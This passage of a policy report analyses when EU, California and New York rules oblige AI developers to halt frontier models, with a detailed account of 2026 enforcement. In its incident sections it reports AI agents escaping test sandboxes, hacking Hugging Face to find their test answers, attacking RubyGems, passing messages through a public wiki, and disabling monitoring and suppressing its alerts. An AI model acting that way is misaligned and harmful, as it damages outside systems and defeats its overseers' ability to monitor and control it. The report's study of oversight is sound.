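Suppose a company places a model in the second tier once it can guide testers through half the steps of a difficult laboratory procedure. If earlier tests underestimated models by up to ten percentage points, the company might place a model in that tier at a score of 40 percent. The Code does not prescribe this calculation, and a company could choose a much smaller margin if it could justify one.

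The margin is particularly useful when tests are ambiguous, as Anthropic's biology tests were. A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold has reason to widen the margin and treat the threshold as crossed.

Finally, the company applies its criteria to the evidence, which includes tests of the model, scenarios of how harm could occur, and estimates of the harm's probability and severity. These estimates can be qualitative. Samwald and colleagues give "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as an example of an adequate format. Allowing qualitative estimates is realistic, given how little data exists on such harms, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a risk meets the company's criteria.

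### When a risk is unacceptable, or soon may be

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory will proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

To continue the earlier example, suppose a partly trained model scores 30 percent and has been gaining five points a month. At that rate, it will reach the company's 40 percent limit in about two months. If the safeguards for the second tier are not ready, the company should act now rather than wait for the model to reach the limit.

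The company must then take appropriate measures before proceeding, including three in particular:

- It must hold the model back from the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
- It must add safety or security safeguards.
- It must identify and analyze the risks again, and make a new decision about whether they are acceptable.

The company can resume once it finds the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it has to repeat the process. The Code sets no end date for the halt.

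The text is unclear about whether developers must pause a training run. None of the three measures mentions it, although the general rule covers development as well as release. Stopping all training would also make little sense, because some safeguards require more training, which developers often use to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

The sensible reading is that a company must stop making the model more capable but may continue the work needed to make it safe. A company could abuse this exception by describing ordinary training as safety work. Under the Code, commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That would count against such a company, but it is no substitute for a clear rule about which kinds of training must stop.

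### How safeguards affect the decision

Risk tiers mainly describe what a model can do, but whether its risk is acceptable also depends on how well safeguards contain it. The Code covers safeguards in two commitments.

Commitment 5 concerns safety mitigations, which reduce the danger from the model's behavior and from the people who use it. Examples include filtering training data, monitoring questions and answers, training a model to refuse some requests, and giving access to vetted users first. These safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning meant to remove them.

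Safeguards must also suit how the company plans to release the model. As under SB 1047, a model could be acceptable if the company runs it on its own servers behind a filter, but unacceptable if users can download it.

A signatory must compare the risk from the model with its safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out its full ability. A large difference would mean that the company's case for release depends heavily on its safeguards, and officials would then know to examine them closely.

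Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and unauthorized access. The company first sets a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a government, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The company must then put in place protections that meet the goal. It may replace some of the protections listed in the Code with others that achieve the same objectives.

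Signatories must include insider threats in their security goal, but the commitment gives them some room to choose which insiders to prepare for, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 protections.

A company has to maintain this protection until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The duty does not apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

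Poor security can make a model unacceptable even if its filters prevent all misuse by customers, and Commitment 4 then requires the company to stop. The risk of theft is also the strongest reason to apply the commitment during training.

### Who makes the decision

The signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, and no official has to approve its decision. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Before release, it must prepare a Model Report that explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how the signatory decided to go ahead. The report must also state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

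The Code calls for a fuller explanation than SB 1047 would have, and it is due before release rather than up to 30 days afterward. But officials who disagree with the report still have to use their powers under the Act to stop the model.

A signatory can revise its framework and must review it at least once a year. It must keep it at least state of the art and record how and why it changes. But every version must contain acceptance criteria, and the company remains committed to proceeding only if its models meet them.

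In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to halt regardless of what competitors do. But it had also signed the Code, so it remained committed to Measure 4.2, which makes no exception for companies whose competitors do not halt.

A company could try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria, for example by counting only the risk that its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. It would then have to explain how those criteria ensure that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, which would be difficult if the competitors' models were already dangerous.

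### Whether the halt reaches training and internal use

Measure 4.2 covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, and the Code is meant to get companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. The Act, however, mainly governs models on the market. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, but not tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains.

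Even the Code's timetable centers on release. During development, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. They must do a full assessment before placing the model on the market, and earlier if the lighter tests or other evidence indicate a need for one. A company could therefore train a model and use it internally for months with only fairly simple automated tests.

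Suppose a signatory discovers halfway through training that a model can help people make a biological weapon and that the model's security is too weak. Under the Code, the company should stop making the model more capable until it fixes the problem. If it instead finishes training, then improves the security and releases the model safely, it has broken its commitment under the Code. It is much less clear that it has broken the law, because it could argue that the Act did not apply before release. However, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48.

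Internal deployment raises a similar problem. One of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that guide how courts interpret a law) says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that uses a dangerous model only to do research for its successor could therefore claim the exemption, and the Commission could cite the statement about systemic risk to dispute the claim.

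The Code is clearer about internal use. Signatories must take account of the models they use as well as those they sell, and must describe in their Model Reports how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models. However, the report is due only when the company wants to put a model on the market, so officials might learn little about a model that stays inside the company. SB 1047's ban would have covered internal use more directly.

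This question became urgent in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own to complete a task) found a way onto the internet during an internal test of hacking skills. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx reports that the agent was looking for the answers to its test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems. A configuration error had left those models connected to the internet.

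Several legal experts doubt that the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's position is a poor basis for a halt. If the law applies only after a model escapes, the Commission cannot use it to require better containment beforehand, though it could still punish the company or demand changes before the next test. The position does have some appeal, because an attack on outside computers is hardly the private research that the exclusion was meant to protect, and one could describe it as an accidental test in real-world conditions.

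### What the Commission can order

Four articles of the Act give the Commission its main powers over model providers. The technology writer Patrick Cornelißen summarizes these articles in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | None directly |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | None directly |
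| 93 | Require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Can change the model's safeguards or take it off the EU market |
| 101 | Impose a fine | None directly |

The Commission will usually begin by requesting information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the company must supply, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have others do so.

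Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern. It can also require the provider to restrict the availability of a model, or to withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might keep a particular version or function out of the EU, while a withdrawal would end the supply of the whole model. A recall would also cover copies already in use, but it would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

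Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. For example, if a company offered to withhold a model until it had stronger filters, the Commission could turn that voluntary halt into a legal requirement. Accepting commitments could also save time, because the company would have less reason to fight the order in court. But a company might use the talks to delay a decision while customers kept using the model.

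The Act sets no specific test for when a withdrawn model may return to the market. Presumably the company would have to convince the Commission that it had dealt with the problem. Article 93 also does not mention ending a training run or internal use. The Commission might argue that its power to demand risk reduction covers these, but the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall concern a model's supply to others.

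Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model, so a company that hides evidence to avoid an order also risks a fine.

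### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Only a few companies make frontier models, so the team could probably read their reports. Testing the models thoroughly is much more work, especially when companies release new ones every few months.

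The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives August 29. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

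The safety inquiry may not have covered all of the more than 30 companies. Mondaq reports that this group received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received the other set of questions, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen said in November that these questions had gone to all the leading AI companies.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the related procedure for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply, according to Mondaq. A request by formal decision is stronger. The August letters therefore did little to compel companies to act, but they let the Commission start collecting evidence.

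In early September, attention shifted to whether companies were reporting incidents. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived.

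A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another incident, in which its agents attacked the software platform RubyGems (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). This may not have broken the law, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. But if companies don't report incidents, the Commission may not know about them, and it can hardly order a halt in response.

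Regnier made the Commission's most direct threat on September 11. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The Commission was also preparing its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

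In October Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent information requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. At that point the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

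The Commission sent the two companies more questions on November 6. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, as DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported. She said all the companies had replied to the August requests and officials were still analyzing their answers. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

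Virkkunen admitted that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and she suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She told ECO that formal investigations were possible, but that requests for information always came first (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

About four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still trying to establish how many such incidents there had been. It had held its powers for only three months, and a regulator can reasonably gather facts before ordering a company to withdraw a product. But if a model had posed an immediate danger in those four months, the decision to stop would have rested largely with the company.

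Uuk summarizes an open letter to European leaders from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They call on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves.

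## California's SB 53: a duty to follow one's own published framework

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts to advise California on regulating frontier AI. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Senator Wiener then wrote a second bill, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

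The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but lets them choose most of its contents. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, so whether a developer must ever stop depends on what it has promised in its framework.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill further before passing it, mainly to satisfy its opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers withhold their assessments of internal use from the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

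### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047 but without the $100 million cost test. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

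SB 53 requires a framework only from large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a convenient test of whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and few customers could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to write a framework.

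Such a start-up would still have to publish basic information about its model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would face none for ignoring these duties. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

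The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
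- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers fewer cyberattacks than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking a power grid. An attack that a person directs closely at every step seems to fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Because SB 53 describes a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, a company might argue that its promises about this kind of hacking are not enforceable.

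### What the framework must cover

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- incorporating national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting and testing capability thresholds for catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on the results of those tests
- reviewing the test results and the adequacy of the safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
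- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

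SB 53's requirement to review safeguards before deployment comes closest to requiring a halt. A company cannot lawfully release a frontier model without some process for considering whether its safeguards are good enough, but the law doesn't specify what must happen if the company finds them inadequate. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's standard of reasonable care and its requirement that developers describe when they would shut a model down.

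The same provision also covers internal deployment, an advance on laws that cover only products. It applies when a company uses a model "extensively", a word the law does not define. Letting thousands of AI agents write the company's software would surely count, but a week of trials by ten engineers probably would not. The provision does not mention training. A developer must describe how it protects the weights of an unreleased model, but SB 53 does not by itself require the developer to stop a training run.

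### When a framework creates a halt

Suppose a company discovers that its new model can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, and that its safeguards are weak. The table shows what SB 53 would require of the company under each of five hypothetical frameworks.

| What the framework provides | What the company does | Has it broken its framework? |
|---|---|---|
| No release until outside testers have failed to defeat the filters for 200 hours | Releases the model after 50 hours of testing | Yes |
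| Safeguards "appropriate to the risk" before release | Releases the model with a weak filter and records its reasons | Possibly, but a breach would be hard to prove |
| A review of safeguards before release | Reviews the safeguards, finds them inadequate and releases the model anyway | Probably not |
| No release without strong safeguards, unless a competitor has released a similar model | Releases the model without strong safeguards after a competitor does | No |
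| Rules for release but none for training | Continues training | No |

The 200-hour rule creates an enforceable duty to halt when safeguards are inadequate. The framework sets the trigger, the required safeguard, the activity that must stop and the condition for resuming, while SB 53 supplies the penalty. The developer still decides first whether it has met the condition, but the Attorney General can check that decision against the 200-hour figure.

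OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, commits the company to not releasing a model rated "high" risk until it has put safeguards in place, according to Fortune (2026). Breaking such a commitment is illegal while it remains in the framework a company publishes under SB 53.

The law therefore gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments. A company takes on much more legal risk by promising to pass a demanding test than by promising to use its judgment, so lawyers will probably remove numbers from later drafts.

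Publication partly counters this, since journalists, customers and legislators can compare frameworks and criticize the evasive ones. The list of ten subjects also sets a minimum, because a company can be fined for failing to publish a compliant document. A company that ignored internal use altogether in its framework would break the law. But the statute gives little guidance on how much detail is enough, so a company that promised to manage internal risks "case by case" might not.

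### Changing the promise

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

A company could therefore delete its 200-hour rule on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish the new framework on April 1. The Attorney General might argue that the law requires a company to comply with the framework it has published, so the old rule was still binding on March 3. The company would reply that the law expressly allows 30 days for publication. The law's text does not settle who is right.

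A company's freedom to change its framework has some limits. Deleting a rule does not excuse a company that had already broken it. A framework must also describe how the developer revisits and updates it, so a company that promised 60 days' notice before weakening a safeguard would have to give that notice, though making that promise is also optional.

Under SB 53, a developer can remove every promise to halt from its framework and still comply, as long as it explains the change and continues to describe its approach to the ten required subjects. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter on this point, because a signatory that rewrites its framework remains committed to halting when risks are unacceptable.

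### False statements

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps the company took under its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

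SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This gives a defense to an evaluator who honestly underestimates a model's risk after careful testing, but not to a company that announces its filters work without having tested them.

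This rule gives the weaker frameworks in the table some force. A company that finds its safeguards inadequate and releases the model anyway may have followed its framework, but it must publish a summary of that finding. Few companies would want to do so, so some might delay the release, while others might avoid reaching a clear finding. The report is also due only at release, which gives the state no time to intervene.

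### What the state learns before something goes wrong

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They could alert officials early to a dangerous model that a company has not released, but the law gives the office no power to halt the model's use.

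All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can report incidents too. From 2027, the office will publish yearly totals without naming companies. It may also let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own.

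The definition of an incident is narrow because several categories cover only events that cause actual harm. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months. Loss of control over a model likewise counts only if it kills or injures someone.

One category of reportable incident does not require any harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether an incident like this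 must be reported depends on whether the agents used deception and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the company is the first to judge both.

Employees may be a better source of early warning. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who learned that managers planned to ignore the 200-hour rule could report this before the model's release if she had reasonable cause to believe that the plan showed either of these.

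Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send them monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, which is a significant gap if a company hires outsiders to test its models. A separate California law still protects other employees who report violations.

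### The penalty, and the missing injunction

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The framework duty covers only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine would have risen with the cost of training the model.

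SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company released a model without a promised safeguard and left it available for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100. Counting each day separately would allow a penalty of $100 million, enough to matter to many developers. No provision clearly supports a daily count, so a company planning a release would probably expect a penalty closer to $1 million.

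SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to block a release. SB 53 provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases, where an employee can ask a judge to stop retaliation. The only remedy in its rules on frameworks is a civil penalty.

The Attorney General might still be able to get an injunction against a company that breaks its own framework. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, and California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits illegal business practices. He could argue that breaking the framework is an illegal practice and ask a judge to order the company to stop. The company would probably answer that the legislature chose fines as the remedy for this offense. The clause preserving other remedies favors the Attorney General, but the argument is untested. Even if he won, the order would enforce a commitment that the company could later remove from its framework.

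### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as "high" as a precaution but had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

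OpenAI had applied safeguards against customers misusing the model. According to the company's list, quoted in Fortune, these included safety training, automated monitoring and a program that limits some advanced capabilities to trusted users. The dispute concerned a different danger, that the model itself might act against OpenAI's wishes.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the framework also required safeguards against this second danger. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, says these are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. If the group is right on both points, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 made binding.

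OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, the company had said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the company's tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

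The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with high cyber capability, which would make their absence a breach. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the company also found that the model could operate alone for long periods. OpenAI had found that this model could not, so there was no breach under its reading.

OpenAI weakened its position somewhat by conceding that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had used the system card to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rules had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This criticism is fair, because a requirement to halt has little value if a company can decide what it means in the same document that announces the release.

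OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but does not disprove it, because a benchmark of software tasks may not measure the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

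A court would have had to decide what the framework meant and then whether the model had the relevant ability. If the Attorney General had to prove a breach, the lack of a good test would have helped OpenAI. But the exception for good-faith statements would not have excused a failure to apply required safeguards, because it covers only false or misleading statements. An honest misreading could still have reduced the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

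The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The public therefore cannot tell whether the office accepted OpenAI's explanation, and there is no public sign that it sought a penalty over the release.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. His comment also suggests that the easiest solution for a company in OpenAI's position is to rewrite the disputed sentence before the next release.

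### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic avoided some of this uncertainty by writing a separate document for the law. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them. It also explains how Anthropic tests models against different levels of capability, applies safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

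Much of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework comes from practices the company developed under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic stated that the new framework would serve as its framework for SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. That policy describes what the company believes good practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

The Frontier Compliance Framework is therefore the document that California can enforce. If the framework promises a safeguard before release and Anthropic omits the safeguard, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy does not in itself violate SB 53. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to halt from that policy in February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, but the state could not enforce the pledge because it was in the policy rather than the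 framework.

The Attorney General could perhaps contest this division. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title, and the Responsible Scaling Policy also contains protocols for managing catastrophic risks. But the law requires a company to publish a framework, not to treat every safety policy as part of it. A court would probably accept the company's choice, since ruling against it would give companies good reason to stop publishing voluntary policies.

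The law still covers the voluntary policy in part, because its ban on misleading statements applies to everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to have completed a review under the Responsible Scaling Policy when it had not, the state could penalize the false claim but not the missing review.

Anthropic argued, accurately, that SB 53 ensures companies cannot abandon such commitments "quietly". A company that removes a commitment from its compliance framework has to publish the change and explain it. This requirement may make some managers reconsider, but it does not prevent them from removing the commitment.

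### Implementation and enforcement in the first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested. The guide treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Regulators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose their practices is meant to make that choice less uncertain.

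Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify choices that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Of these, the level of detail matters most for a halt, because the state cannot enforce a commitment too vague to violate. The researchers also conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They call the law a "critical first step" and expect others to follow.

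They write that this approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. SB 53 provides limited means of doing so. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, and the Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but the statute gives no one the power to test a model before release. Lawmakers had removed audits that would have provided some of this verification, and returned to outside audits in a separate law in 2026.

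The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 changed the politics of the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom later signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

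In September the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) stated that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. This responsibility is broader than any SB 53 provision on testing, since a developer's testing duties under that law depend largely on its own framework.

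On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accused the company of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about its precautions. His office says the attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

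California's suit reportedly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law. Neither the Associated Press nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53 in covering the suit. If Bonta chose to rely on older laws, one plausible reason is that a nuisance claim can address the danger OpenAI's testing created, whatever its framework promised. Another is that he would not have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

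The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. The order he seeks would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and he also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The order matters far more than the penalty, which would be only $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation.

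If Bonta wins, a judge will have imposed safeguards that OpenAI did not choose, which no one has the power to do under SB 53 alone. But he filed the suit four months after the attack, and its reported demands concern how OpenAI tests its models, not whether it may continue to develop them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an injunction would halt development as well as release unless that safeguard was in place.

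## New York's RAISE Act: a release ban passed and then removed

Less than nine months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a similar ban on releasing dangerous models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which passed both houses on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. In March 2026 she signed a second bill that replaced the act's contents with rules modeled on SB 53 and left out the ban.

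### The clause that both houses passed

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from using or releasing any frontier model whose deployment would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Before deployment, the developer also had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Together, these clauses required a developer with weak safeguards to hold its model back until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

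Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing certain crimes without meaningful human intervention.

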